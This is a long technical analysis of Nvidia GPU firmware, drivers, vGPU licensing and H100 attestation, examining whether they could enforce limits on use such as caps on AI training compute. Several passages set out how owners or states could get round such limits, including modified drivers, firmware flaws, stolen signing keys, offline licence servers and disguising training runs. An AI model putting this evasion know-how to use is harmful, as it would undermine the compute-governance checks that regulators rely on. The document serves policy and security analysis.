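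I would separate usefulness from control here, because the move improved one and reduced the other.

Owners who want a working card under an open driver are better off. The host driver is now easy to change, but it makes fewer of the decisions about how the chip behaves, which limits owners who want to make those decisions themselves.

### Where owners can still switch GSP-RM off

Some owners can avoid GSP-RM entirely. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the manual for Linux driver 575.64, says that the driver uses the firmware by default on Turing and later GPUs, but that setting NVreg_EnableGpuFirmware to 0 turns it off. The host driver then does the work on the CPU. NVIDIA documents an equivalent setting in driver 595.80 for the FreeBSD operating system. Only the closed modules allow owners to turn the firmware off, because the open ones lack the necessary code.

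| GPUs | Nvidia's closed modules | Nvidia's open modules | Nouveau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | No GSP | Not supported | No GSP |
| Turing, and Ampere except GA100 | On by default, can be switched off | Required | Optional, but needed for reclocking |
| GA100 | On by default, can be switched off | Required | Required |
| Ada Lovelace, Hopper | On by default, can be switched off | Required | Required |
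| Grace Hopper, Blackwell | Not supported | Required | Required |

The entries for the closed modules combine Nvidia's manual with its 2024 list of supported GPUs. The manual lists no exceptions, but an individual product could behave differently. Nova requires GSP-RM on every card it supports.

The direction is clear from the last row. On Blackwell, neither Nvidia's supported drivers nor the open alternatives can manage the GPU without GSP-RM.

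### A limit in the host driver and a limit in GSP-RM

If Nvidia put a cap on a card's clock speed in the open host modules, an owner who didn't want the cap could delete the relevant lines and compile the rest. The GPU would still accept the modified driver, since GSP-RM already takes requests from nouveau and Nova, which Nvidia did not sign.

A cap in the closed host module would be harder to remove, but people can replace that module too. In December 2026 the developer Eric Hartford released an early version of nvdriver, a substitute he produced with AI-assisted reverse engineering. According to Gerke's *Mehr Leistung und weniger Einschränkungen*, it is meant to lift several of Nvidia's software restrictions, such as the block on direct communication between GeForce cards. Hartford's main test used Tesla V100 cards, which have no GSP. He raised their memory clock from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz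 and measured about 27% more memory bandwidth. The project is experimental, some users report crashes, and Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* notes that nobody has independently verified the performance claims. The driver still needs firmware from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*.

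If the cap were in GSP-RM, rewriting the host driver would not remove it. The new driver would still have to request a higher clock from GSP-RM, and a modified GSP-RM would fail the signature check. On Turing to Hopper cards, the owner could try switching the firmware off and using the closed host driver, so Nvidia would have to put the same cap in that driver or remove the setting that switches the firmware off. This workaround is already unavailable on Blackwell.

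The owner could also load a GSP-RM version from before the cap, unless rollback protection blocked it. But older firmware does not support a new generation of GPUs, so if the first GSP-RM release for that generation already contained the cap, the owner would have no earlier version to load.

A flaw in GSP-RM could be another way around the cap. The firmware has millions of bytes of code and accepts many kinds of message from a host that the owner controls, so an attacker has many places to look for a flaw.

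GSP-RM manages the clocks itself, so it could enforce a maximum speed without relying on information from the host. But enforcing a rule about who is using the card, or for what purpose, would require information that the clock hardware does not provide. If the host driver supplied that information, the owner could change the driver to falsify it, and the signature on GSP-RM would not prevent this.

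## The cryptocurrency mining limiter of 2021

In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they mined Ethereum, then the largest cryptocurrency mined mainly with GPUs. Nvidia called these cards Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. The limiter was meant to slow only this kind of computation, whereas withholding PMU firmware had slowed games and scientific programs alike.

### The announcement for the RTX 3060

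Miners make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays those who find an answer. They measure their speed, called the hash rate, in millions of guesses per second (MH/s). *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that an RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day, and that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet while shops had few left for gamers.

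Nvidia responded on 18 February 2021 by announcing that drivers for the coming RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). It also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, without display outputs.

According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia said it was not limiting GPUs it had already sold. Smith and Cutress doubted that it could have limited those cards, because their owners could keep their existing drivers. The desktop RTX 3060 was a better place to start, since every driver for it had contained the limiter.

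### Why Ethereum mining was easy to recognise

Ethereum's mining algorithm, Ethash, worked roughly like this:

1. The miner's software generated a large dataset from a seed based on earlier block numbers. The dataset changed about every five days and grew over time.
2. The GPU combined the header of a proposed block with a trial number, called a nonce, and hashed them.
3. It used the result to pick a place in the dataset, read 128 bytes from there and mixed them in. It did this 64 times, and each result determined where to read next.
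4. It hashed the final mixture. If the result was below a target set by the network, the miner had found an answer. Otherwise the GPU tried another nonce.

The miner looked for a nonce n such that H(b, n) < T, where b is the block header, H is Ethash and T is the target. *Mining algorithms*, a page on Ethereum's website, describes this as a brute-force search.

Each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total. An RTX 3080 mining at 98 MH/s read about 800 gigabytes per second from scattered memory locations and did little arithmetic on the data. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, considered this pattern easy to tell apart from those of games and even other computing programs.

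Ethereum's designers had chosen a memory-heavy algorithm, Ethash, so that people could mine on ordinary hardware. A chip built only for mining gains little when memory is the bottleneck. One Ethereum Improvement Proposal estimated that such a chip could be about twice as efficient as a GPU for Ethash, compared with about 1,000 times for SHA256, which Bitcoin uses. Ethash's heavy use of memory also made mining on GPUs easy to detect.

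Miners could not switch to a less conspicuous algorithm either, because the network accepted only Ethash solutions. The same proposal described a replacement, ProgPoW, which Ethereum's main network never adopted. ProgPoW would have added a random sequence of arithmetic that changed every 2 to 12 minutes. This would have made mining harder to detect by looking for particular instructions, although the heavy memory traffic would have remained.

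### Hash rates and the cards Nvidia added

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the LHR label would tell buyers which version they were getting, since Nvidia had first sold these models without a limit. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090.

| Card | Full rate (MH/s) | Limited rate (MH/s) | Limit introduced |
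|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 48.5 | about 24 | February 2021 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60 | 30 | May 2021 |
| RTX 3070 | 62 | about 31 | May 2021 |
| RTX 3080 | 98 | about 49 | May 2021 |
| RTX 3090 | 121 | no limit | never |

The full rate for the RTX 3060 comes from KitGuru, and the other full rates come from Smith and Cutress. The limited rate for the RTX 3060 Ti comes from Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*. The other limited rates are half the full rates, based on Nvidia's announcement. In 2022 Nvidia added the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB RTX 3080, both with a revised limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

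Halving the rate made mining less attractive but still worthwhile. By Smith's estimate, an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn a profit of about $5 a day in March 2021, enough to recover its $329 list price in about 66 days. With the limit, this would take twice as long, or longer if the card's electricity use did not also fall by half.

### What Nvidia stated and what others inferred

Nvidia first told PC Gamer that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then said more precisely that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver because of a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)". The BIOS here is the VBIOS. The second statement covered only removal by end users, and Nvidia itself soon removed the limiter by mistake.

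Nvidia did not publish the handshake's design, the attributes the limiter looked for or how the driver slowed the card. Smith and Cutress could not tell whether the driver would lower the clock speed or confine mining to half of the hardware. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, described the protection as signature checks on the VBIOS and the driver. He also reported that the driver apparently checked the width of the card's connection to the computer. If so, the limiter checked how the owner had installed the card as well as which program it was running.

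Two German outlets, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that a different Nvidia driver was enough to restore full speed. This suggests that the driver detected mining, as Nvidia had said from the start, but it doesn't rule out a handshake, because that driver was genuine and would have passed one. To rule it out, someone would have had to run the card at full speed with an altered driver. TechPowerUp therefore went too far when it concluded from Nvidia's mistake that the limiter was "purely driver based" and dismissed the talk of a handshake.

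The timing is also consistent with a limiter in the host driver, since GSP-RM was not yet the default on GeForce cards. Owners could not avoid the limiter by installing nouveau, because nouveau could not yet change the clock speeds of Ampere cards.

### How long the limit held

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. About two weeks later, Nvidia released a beta driver that lifted the mining limit in some configurations.

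The limiter worked better at first on the cards that Nvidia added in May. By August, PC Gamer's *Nvidia's mining limiter hacked* reported a partial workaround that raised LHR cards from half to about 70% of their full hash rate. In early 2022, thieves who had stolen company data demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter, and Nvidia refused, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022) confirmed the breach. In May 2022, a mining company claimed to have fully restored the speed of some cards. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported the claim, as did TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*, which did not include a test of its own.

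Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, according to *Dagger-Hashimoto*, another page on its website. By then, the May 2021 cards had kept the full limit for about eleven weeks and part of it for about eleven months. That may have helped Nvidia discourage miners during a shortage, but it would be a poor result for a rule that has to hold for the life of a chip.

### A valid signature on a faulty driver

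Nvidia said its beta driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter. It withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it and could share it. Smith pointed out that the RTX 3060 accepted the driver because it was a legitimate, signed Nvidia release, and that the driver had no expiry date. The driver did less damage than it might have because it was for Windows and most large miners used Linux.

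No attacker had to break any cryptography, because Nvidia had signed the faulty driver. A separate signing key for internal builds would not have prevented this, because Nvidia intended to release the driver and would have signed it as a public one. Nvidia needed to check that the finished driver still enforced the limit before releasing it.

Nvidia's remedy worked only on new cards. From mid-May, it shipped RTX 3060s with a VBIOS that, according to Smith, required a minimum driver version and so would not work with the faulty driver. This is a form of rollback protection. Cards sold before then still had the old VBIOS, and owners who wanted to mine had no reason to update it. A permission that expired, such as a time-limited licence, would have limited the damage without the owners' cooperation.

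### Disguise and false positives

Billy Tallis, commenting under Smith and Cutress's article, compared the limiter with Intel's restrictions on overclocking (running a processor above its rated speed). He argued that a chip can easily measure its own clock speed, but that working out what a program is trying to do is "an entirely different kind of problem". He thought Nvidia was in effect adding an antivirus engine to its driver.

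Like antivirus software, the limiter faces opponents who can adapt. GPU programs need no signature, so miners can rewrite theirs repeatedly and run each version on their own cards to see at once whether it slows down. Nvidia has to choose its detection rules before it releases a driver, and those rules stay the same until the owner installs a different driver.

Another commenter replied that cryptocurrencies are much less adaptable than viruses, since changing the mining algorithm means splitting the currency in two. That is a good reason to expect Ethereum mining to be easy to limit, but the full limit on the May cards lasted less than three months.

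A detector can also slow programs it was not meant to affect. Tallis expected Nvidia's to trigger too readily. Nvidia said that LHR cards were otherwise identical to the originals, and Smith had not seen the limit trigger in any other use of the RTX 3060. His experience offers some reassurance about common programs, but less about unusual ones that resemble mining. For example, a program that searches a huge graph or database may, like mining, make scattered reads and do little arithmetic.

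When mining is rare, even a detector with a low error rate can slow more other programs than miners. Suppose that one job in 1,000 is mining, and that a detector catches every miner but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 1,000 jobs, it would slow the one miner and about ten other programs. Nvidia could help the developers of those programs by publishing what the detector looks for, but miners could use the same information to evade it.

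### Is AI training easier to recognise than mining?

In some ways, a large training run should be easier to detect than mining. It can keep thousands of GPUs busy for weeks, whereas a miner can work with a single card, so a detector would have far more activity to observe. Training also repeats a cycle in which the GPUs run examples through the model, work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, exchange the results and update the parameters. The exchanges create regular bursts of traffic between chips, which would be hard to hide completely, and hiding them would probably slow the run.

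Other differences make training harder to recognise than mining. Miners had to use Ethash because Ethereum's network rejected any other answer, whereas developers are free to change a model's structure, the precision of its numbers, the batch size and the way the GPUs divide the work. Training also consists largely of matrix multiplication, which finished models and many scientific simulations use too. Some training methods make a model generate large amounts of text and learn from the results, so much of the run looks like ordinary use.

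A detector that monitored a whole data centre would probably recognise a large training run if the operator made no effort to hide it. If the operator did try to hide the run, detecting it from inside a single GPU would be harder than detecting Ethereum mining was for Nvidia.

A rule against training runs above a certain size would also be harder to enforce. Nvidia slowed every miner, so its driver only had to recognise mining. A rule on training would have to allow small runs and stop large ones, although a single GPU may be doing much the same work in both. To tell them apart, the GPU would need reliable information about the other chips in the run.

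## Licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia's virtual-GPU software enforces a simpler rule than the mining limiter did. It checks whether a virtual machine holds a paid licence and, if not, restricts that machine's GPU in stages. The restrictions apply whatever programs the machine is running, so the software doesn't have to recognise what they are doing.

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs several VMs on one physical server. Nvidia says its vGPU software works alongside the hypervisor to create virtual GPUs, so that several VMs can share one physical GPU. A company might use it to run several engineers' graphics workstations on one card in a server room.

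Nvidia sells different licences for streamed applications, office desktops and professional graphics workstations. The company says customers can buy a perpetual licence or an annual subscription. They need an Nvidia enterprise account to download the software.

### How a VM gets a licence

NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes the usual case, a VM with a network connection:

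1. The customer buys licences, which appear in its account on Nvidia's licensing portal, and assigns them to a licence server.
2. An administrator creates a small file, the client configuration token, and copies it into the VM. The VM uses the information in this file to find the server.
3. When the VM starts, an Nvidia service inside it sends the server a request over an encrypted connection. The administrator can also set the service to wait until a user logs in.
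4. If a suitable licence is free, the server issues it to the VM for a limited time.
5. When the VM shuts down, it returns the licence, and the server can issue it to another VM.

The licences belong to a shared pool, so a customer with 100 of them can set up 300 VMs, but only 100 can hold a licence at a time. A VM that fails to get a licence keeps trying. In the guide's sample logs from 2018, it retries about every 100 seconds when no licence is free and every 12 to 18 seconds when it cannot reach the server.

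A licence lasts one day by default, so a VM that has one can run for up to a day without reaching the server. The administrator can choose any period from 10 minutes to seven days, using a setting inside the VM. The VM renews the licence over the same kind of connection it used to get it. The guide does not specify how long before expiry the VM tries to renew.

If a VM stops abruptly, it may not return its licence. NVIDIA (2025) warned that such licences stay unavailable for seven days, which seems to conflict with the default licence period of one day. The warning may describe an older default, since Nvidia suggests shortening the licence period as a remedy.

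### Sites without a connection to Nvidia

Nvidia can host the licence server, or the customer can run one on its own premises. An on-site server has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator downloads a licence file from the portal and uploads it to the server. The server then issues licences over the site's internal network.

A VM with no network connection can use a node-locked licence, a file that the administrator installs on that VM. In October 2026, with version 4.0.0 of its licence system, NVIDIA began letting customers generate these files on the portal without setting up a server first.

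The choice of server determines how quickly Nvidia could cut off a customer. If Nvidia hosts the server and stops renewing licences, the licence of a VM with the default settings runs out within about a day. An on-site server can keep issuing one-day licences without Nvidia's involvement for as long as its own file is valid. Since version 3.4, Nvidia has limited the file's validity to three years from the date of download. A customer with an on-site server can therefore use the short licences to control its own VMs closely, but Nvidia may have to wait up to three years to cut that customer off.

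The same would be true of any offline licensing scheme in which a local server passes on permissions. An outside party's control depends on the validity period of the file it issues.

Nvidia presented the three-year limit as a security improvement. It also told customers to upgrade their on-site servers to version 3.4 or later before installing vGPU release 18, warning that licensing could otherwise fail. Customers who wanted the newer release therefore had to accept a licence file that expires.

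### What an unlicensed VM can still do

Nvidia's guide for releases 16.0 to 16.14 lists the restrictions below for a VM that has not obtained a licence since it started. Nvidia has since reached release 21, so the details may have changed.

| Time since the VM started | Graphics | CUDA programs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full capability | Full capability |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second | Slower, by an unspecified amount |
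| More than 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second; some applications fail to start or display correctly | Stop working |

The graphics failures in the last row occur because the software also limits the resources a virtual GPU can reserve. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists the same final restrictions. The restrictions end as soon as the VM obtains a licence, although users may have to restart applications they opened before then.

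Suppose an engineer's VM starts at 9:00 on Monday while the licence server is down. She opens a 3D model and starts a long CUDA simulation.

- **Monday, 9:00.** Both programs run normally. The VM keeps requesting a licence in the background.
- **Monday, 9:20.** The model now moves at no more than 15 frames per second, and the simulation slows down. She can still work, but she'll probably call the IT department.
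- **Tuesday, 9:00.** The display drops to 3 frames per second and the simulation fails.
- **Tuesday, 11:00.** An administrator repairs the server. The VM obtains a licence, probably within half a minute, and regains its full capability. The engineer restarts her simulation.
- **Tuesday, 12:00.** The server fails again before the VM has renewed its licence. Nothing changes for the engineer, because the licence is valid until 11:00 on Wednesday.
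- **Wednesday, 11:00.** The licence expires and the VM displays a warning.

The guide does not specify what happens next. Its restrictions are for a VM that has failed to obtain a licence, and they are timed from when the VM started. This VM did obtain a licence, and it has been running for 50 hours. It might get another 20 minutes at full capability, or the software might apply the strictest limits at once.

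Nvidia has good reasons to restrict VMs gradually. An immediate stop would destroy a customer's work whenever the network failed for a few minutes, and some licence failures are unrelated to payment. Nvidia says a VM cannot obtain a licence if its clock differs from the licence server's by more than 10 minutes, often because one machine has not adjusted for daylight saving time. In November 2026, Nvidia also listed a known fault that makes licensing fail after some Linux driver upgrades. To reduce interruptions, customers can run up to nine on-site licence servers as backups for one another.

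### Where the check runs

The product has two main pieces of software. Nvidia's vGPU Manager runs on the physical server, and a graphics driver, called the guest driver, runs inside each VM. Both run on the CPU, so neither is firmware.

The guest software handles part of the licensing. An Nvidia service in the VM requests the licence, and on Windows its settings are stored with those of the graphics driver. The 20-minute and 24-hour limits also run from when the VM has started and loaded that driver. But Nvidia says only that enforcement is "through software", not which component limits the frame rate or makes CUDA fail. The vGPU Manager may well do some of the enforcement, especially limiting each virtual GPU's resources.

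The client guide does not mention any role for the GPU's firmware, but this is only weak evidence that the firmware has none. The guide also covers licensed Maxwell and Pascal cards, which have no GSP, so the licence check on those cards cannot depend on GSP-RM. GSP-RM might take part in the check on newer cards, which would make the restrictions harder to remove.

Eric Hartford, the developer of the experimental nvdriver, reported in late 2026 that many of Nvidia's product restrictions are in driver code that runs on the CPU, but his account remains unconfirmed.

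For some uses, the software does not check for a licence. If a customer assigns a whole physical GPU to one VM for ordinary office applications, the contract requires a licence, but the VM never requests one. Nvidia's status command then reports the product as licensed. For streamed applications, the customer must buy a licence for every simultaneous user, but the software checks for only one, and Nvidia relies on the contract for the rest.

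The licensing system also relies on customers wanting Nvidia's support. Nvidia describes its on-site licence server as a "secure, hardened environment" with strict controls on access, but the server includes open-source libraries whose terms require Nvidia to let customers update them. Nvidia warns that a server with altered libraries is no longer eligible for support.

### A paying customer and a state under restriction

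Losing support is a serious penalty for most companies, which want security fixes, drivers for new operating systems and help when employees cannot open their desktops. Nvidia includes updates and support with annual subscriptions, so a customer that stops paying loses them along with the right to run the software. Nvidia can also sue a company for breach of contract, putting the company's assets and reputation at risk.

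Because of these pressures, the software mainly has to stop companies from using more licences than they bought, whether by accident or through mild dishonesty, and does not have to withstand a determined opponent. The scheme can succeed commercially despite some evasion if most customers pay. Nvidia's guides explain how the restrictions work but contain no figures on how many customers evade them.

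Suppose a treaty limited how much computation a state could perform, and the state regretted signing it. If the government believed that national security depended on AI, it could assign skilled engineers to study the licensing software for months. It could also do without Nvidia's support and would have little to fear from a breach-of-contract suit. It could cite secrecy as a respectable reason to keep its data centres offline.

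Several features that are reasonable for customers would become weaknesses if the licences were used to enforce limits on use. The licence server identifies a VM by its MAC address, which is a network address, rather than by a secret built into the GPU. Comparing the clocks of the server and the VM helps to detect a machine with the wrong time, but at an isolated site the customer administers both machines, so an outside inspector could trust neither clock. The limits on an unlicensed VM depend only on the time since it last started, not on how much it has computed.

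A large AI developer may not need the licensed vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several users, because training a large model takes many whole GPUs. Withholding the software would hardly slow such a developer's training.

A state might still accept conditions it disliked in order to keep buying new GPUs, with the firmware and drivers for them, much as Nvidia's customers accepted expiring licence files to get release 18. But this leverage would be weak against a state that had already stockpiled enough chips or could make its own.

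The commercial model suits domestic regulation better. Like Nvidia's existing customers, an AI company in a country that enforces a limit wants updates and can be fined by a court. Regulators could reuse much of the licensing procedure, including the short renewal periods and the licence files for isolated sites. They would still have to make the licence apply to the whole chip and decide how far to trust the company not to change the software on its own CPUs.

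## Device identity and attestation on the H100

Nvidia's vGPU licence server recognises a virtual machine by its network address, which an administrator can change. The H100 has a better form of identity because each chip contains its own secret key and can use it to sign a report on the firmware it is running. Someone can then check the chip and its firmware remotely without trusting the machine's operator.

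Nvidia built attestation on the H100 for confidential computing, to reassure customers who rent GPUs in other companies' data centres. A use limit could rely on the same attestation reports, but it would have to work against the GPU's owner, who can do several things that confidential computing was not designed to prevent.

### How Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start

On Ampere GPUs, the host driver coordinates several programs on two processors before GSP-RM can start. Hopper and Blackwell leave most of this work to the FSP. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the new sequence:

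1. The FSP starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. It runs independently of the CPU and completes its own secure boot before the driver loads.
2. The driver reads a register repeatedly until it shows that the FSP is ready.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of a small firmware program, the FMC. The message also contains a SHA-384 hash (384 bits long), an RSA-3K public key (3,072 bits long) and a signature.
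4. The FSP checks the signature using the key and the hash. If it is valid, the FSP starts the FMC.
5. The FMC verifies GSP-RM, loads it and starts it on the GSP.

Gu and colleagues write that FMC stands for "First Mutable Code", meaning the first code on the GSP that Nvidia can replace after making the chip.

The FSP also has replaceable firmware. According to a reply that Gu and colleagues attribute to an Nvidia engineer, in the Nvidia forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, some boards have a separate security chip that controls the flash memory holding this firmware. That chip authenticates the firmware, and the FSP's read-only code then authenticates it again.

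The kernel documentation describes a Blackwell start-up without SEC2, but Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP in place of the FSP. Both accounts could be right, for different Blackwell products.

### How the FSP recognises Nvidia's key

In step 3, the FSP receives the public key from the host driver, which the owner controls. Hubbard (2026) posted a patch for the nova-core driver that copies the hash, key and signature from the firmware file. If the FSP accepted any key, an owner could generate a new key pair, sign altered firmware with the private key and put the public key in the file. The signature would be valid, but it would not prove that Nvidia had signed the firmware.

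To confirm that the key is Nvidia's, the FSP must therefore compare it with something that the owner cannot change. Neither the kernel documentation nor Gu and colleagues describe this step, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write only that secure boot verifies that Nvidia signed the firmware.

A common solution is to store the accepted keys, or their hashes, in read-only memory or fuses. OpenTitan, an open design for security chips, documents its version in full. According to its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, the verification code can store up to eight keys, and the manufacturer can permanently invalidate any of them during production if someone compromises the matching private key.

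Anyone with a stolen signing key could sign firmware that omits a limit on use, and every chip that accepted the key would run it. A government that wanted to rely on the H100's firmware would therefore need to know how many keys its security processor (the FSP) accepts, who holds the private keys, and whether Nvidia can revoke a stolen key on chips it has already sold.

### Settings stored on the card

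Some of a GPU's behaviour depends on settings that an administrator can change without installing new firmware. Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC) is the FSP's system for reading and changing them. The Linux kernel documentation gives four examples:

- vGPU mode, which prepares the GPU for sharing between virtual machines
- error correction, which detects and repairs faulty bits in memory
- confidential computing mode
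- the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs

Each setting has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a persistent value, which the card stores and applies from the next restart onwards.

The machine's administrator can change at least some of these settings. Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how to turn the mode on or off for a cluster or a single server. Nvidia's *Releases*, a list of changes to its GPU administration tools, lists a command added in May 2026 that writes directly to a PRC setting by number. The public documents do not establish which settings the FSP lets an administrator write, or whether changing any of them requires Nvidia's approval.

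A tenant, meaning a customer who rents the GPU, probably has less power than the operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia excludes permanent administrative access from "in-band control", meaning control through the GPU's normal connection to the computer. They worry that a malicious tenant could otherwise leave the GPU unusable for the next tenant.

A compute cap stored as an ordinary PRC setting would not restrain the card's owner, who could change it back. To enforce the cap, the FSP would have to reject any change that lacked a signed authorisation from someone other than the owner. The card already has a place to store a cap and a processor that could protect it, but Nvidia has not described such an authorisation.

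Combining the vGPU licences with attestation would also currently be difficult. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a reference design for servers with RTX Pro 6000 cards, lists vGPU as unsupported in a configuration that uses confidential computing.

### From the fused key to a signed report

When Nvidia makes an H100, it burns a unique Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

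The chip does not sign its reports with this key. During start-up it derives a second pair, the attestation key, by mixing its fused secret with measurements of the firmware. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware or of a configuration. In simplified form,

a = F(s, m)

where s is the fused secret, m stands for the firmware measurements, F is the mixing function and a is the private attestation key. Different firmware gives a different m, and therefore a different a. If an attacker uses a flaw in one firmware version to steal its attestation key, the key should not work for a corrected version. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links the report to the chip.

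Gu and colleagues describe how a customer checks the GPU from inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the operator cannot read it:

1. The verifier, a program in the virtual machine, collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU, for the attestation key and the device key. The other three come from the driver and lead up to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
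3. The verifier requests a report. A user's account in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* includes a nonce here, a fresh random number that prevents the operator from passing off an old report as new.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and VBIOS. The verifier checks the signature using the attestation certificate.
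5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions. Nvidia signs the files that contain them, so the verifier checks these signatures too.
6. The verifier compares each measurement with the values Nvidia allows. A single mismatch is enough for it to reject the GPU.
7. If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and send it work.

It is unclear which processor produces the report. Nvidia's patents say SEC2 handles attestation, a 2023 Nvidia talk said the FSP does, and the forum reply on the root of trust says firmware on the GSP signs the message. Gu and colleagues argue that using the FSP or SEC2 makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. An inspector looking for flaws would still want to know which processor's code to examine.

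### A pass and a failure

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 to analyse patient records, and the GPU uses driver 535.104.05 and VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01. Nvidia's public service has reference files for both versions, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body.

The hospital's verifier finds that all five certificates are valid and that Nvidia has revoked none of them. It sends a random number and receives a report containing the same number. The report's signature is correct, and all its measurements match the reference values. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verifier reports separately, such as whether the signatures on the report and the reference files are valid. In this case all the results are true, so the hospital sends its records.

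The next day, the operator restarts the same GPU in developer-tools mode, which keeps encryption on but makes the performance counters available again. The GPU is still genuine, and its certificates should still be valid. But according to NVIDIA's release notes, the attestation report clearly identifies a GPU in this mode and attestation fails, so the hospital withholds its records.

The failed check gave the hospital a reason to withhold its data, but the operator can still use the GPU for other work.

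### How much each check depends on Nvidia

After selling a chip, Nvidia can withdraw its approval by revoking the chip's certificate. Nvidia's *API Documentation* says that its revocation service can return a status of good, revoked or unknown for a certificate. If Nvidia has revoked a GPU's certificate, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement, but the user can ignore this advice. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which makes the verifier show a warning.

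The reference files also have certificates, so Nvidia can withdraw its approval of a flawed firmware version in the same way. A chip may continue to run the old version, but a verifier that checks the certificate's status can reject it. This gives a remote verifier some of the benefit of rollback protection even where the chip has none. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also warns that servers with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. That could mean that the hardware blocks the older firmware, or only that Nvidia won't help if something goes wrong.

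A verifier run by another company still needs information from Nvidia. Intel's attestation service, for example, includes a local verifier that relies on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status. For isolated sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores copies of this information on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia. A stored copy doesn't include revocations issued since its last update, so an isolated site has to decide how old a copy it will accept.

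A regulator that used attestation reports would depend on Nvidia to issue the device certificates, sign the firmware and publish the values that count as correct. A report that passes every check shows that the GPU runs firmware Nvidia approves of, but the regulator would need to examine the firmware to know that it contains the limit on use and nothing that undermines it.

### Inside the H100's confidential mode

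In a study presented at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys in 2026, Gu and colleagues examined how well the H100 protects a customer's data. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s. It did not yet support confidential computing on several GPUs at once, so they assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine.

The researchers intercepted the traffic between the driver and the GPU by adding recording code to the open parts of the driver and replacing a software library to observe the closed parts using encryption. They found that the driver and the GPU first agree on a shared secret and then derive 44 keys from it, each for a particular kind of traffic.

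The researchers also tested how much of the GPU the operator can still see. A computer reaches the H100's control registers through a 16 MB range of addresses. They read the whole range 4 bytes at a time (4,194,304 reads), first with confidential computing off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
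| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The share of zeros with the mode off is the remainder after subtracting the other two results. The number of positions that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the mode hides nearly everything the operator could read with it off. These are shares of addresses rather than working registers, because a zero can mean either that the GPU is blocking a register or that the address has none. The scan did not test writing. Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to explain what the 1,042 exposed positions do and why the operator needs them.

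They then examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What the GPU and driver protect | What remains exposed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | The contents of the commands | Information about the queue, which an attacker could use to observe commands or disturb their order |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing that may reveal the size of a transfer |
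| Reports of memory faults | The details of each fault | The fact that a new fault has occurred |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Most commands and data | Some control information on one channel |
| Clearing of memory after use | The commands, against alteration | The commands are readable, and the signals that report completion are unprotected |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Nvidia has not published the code that handles them |

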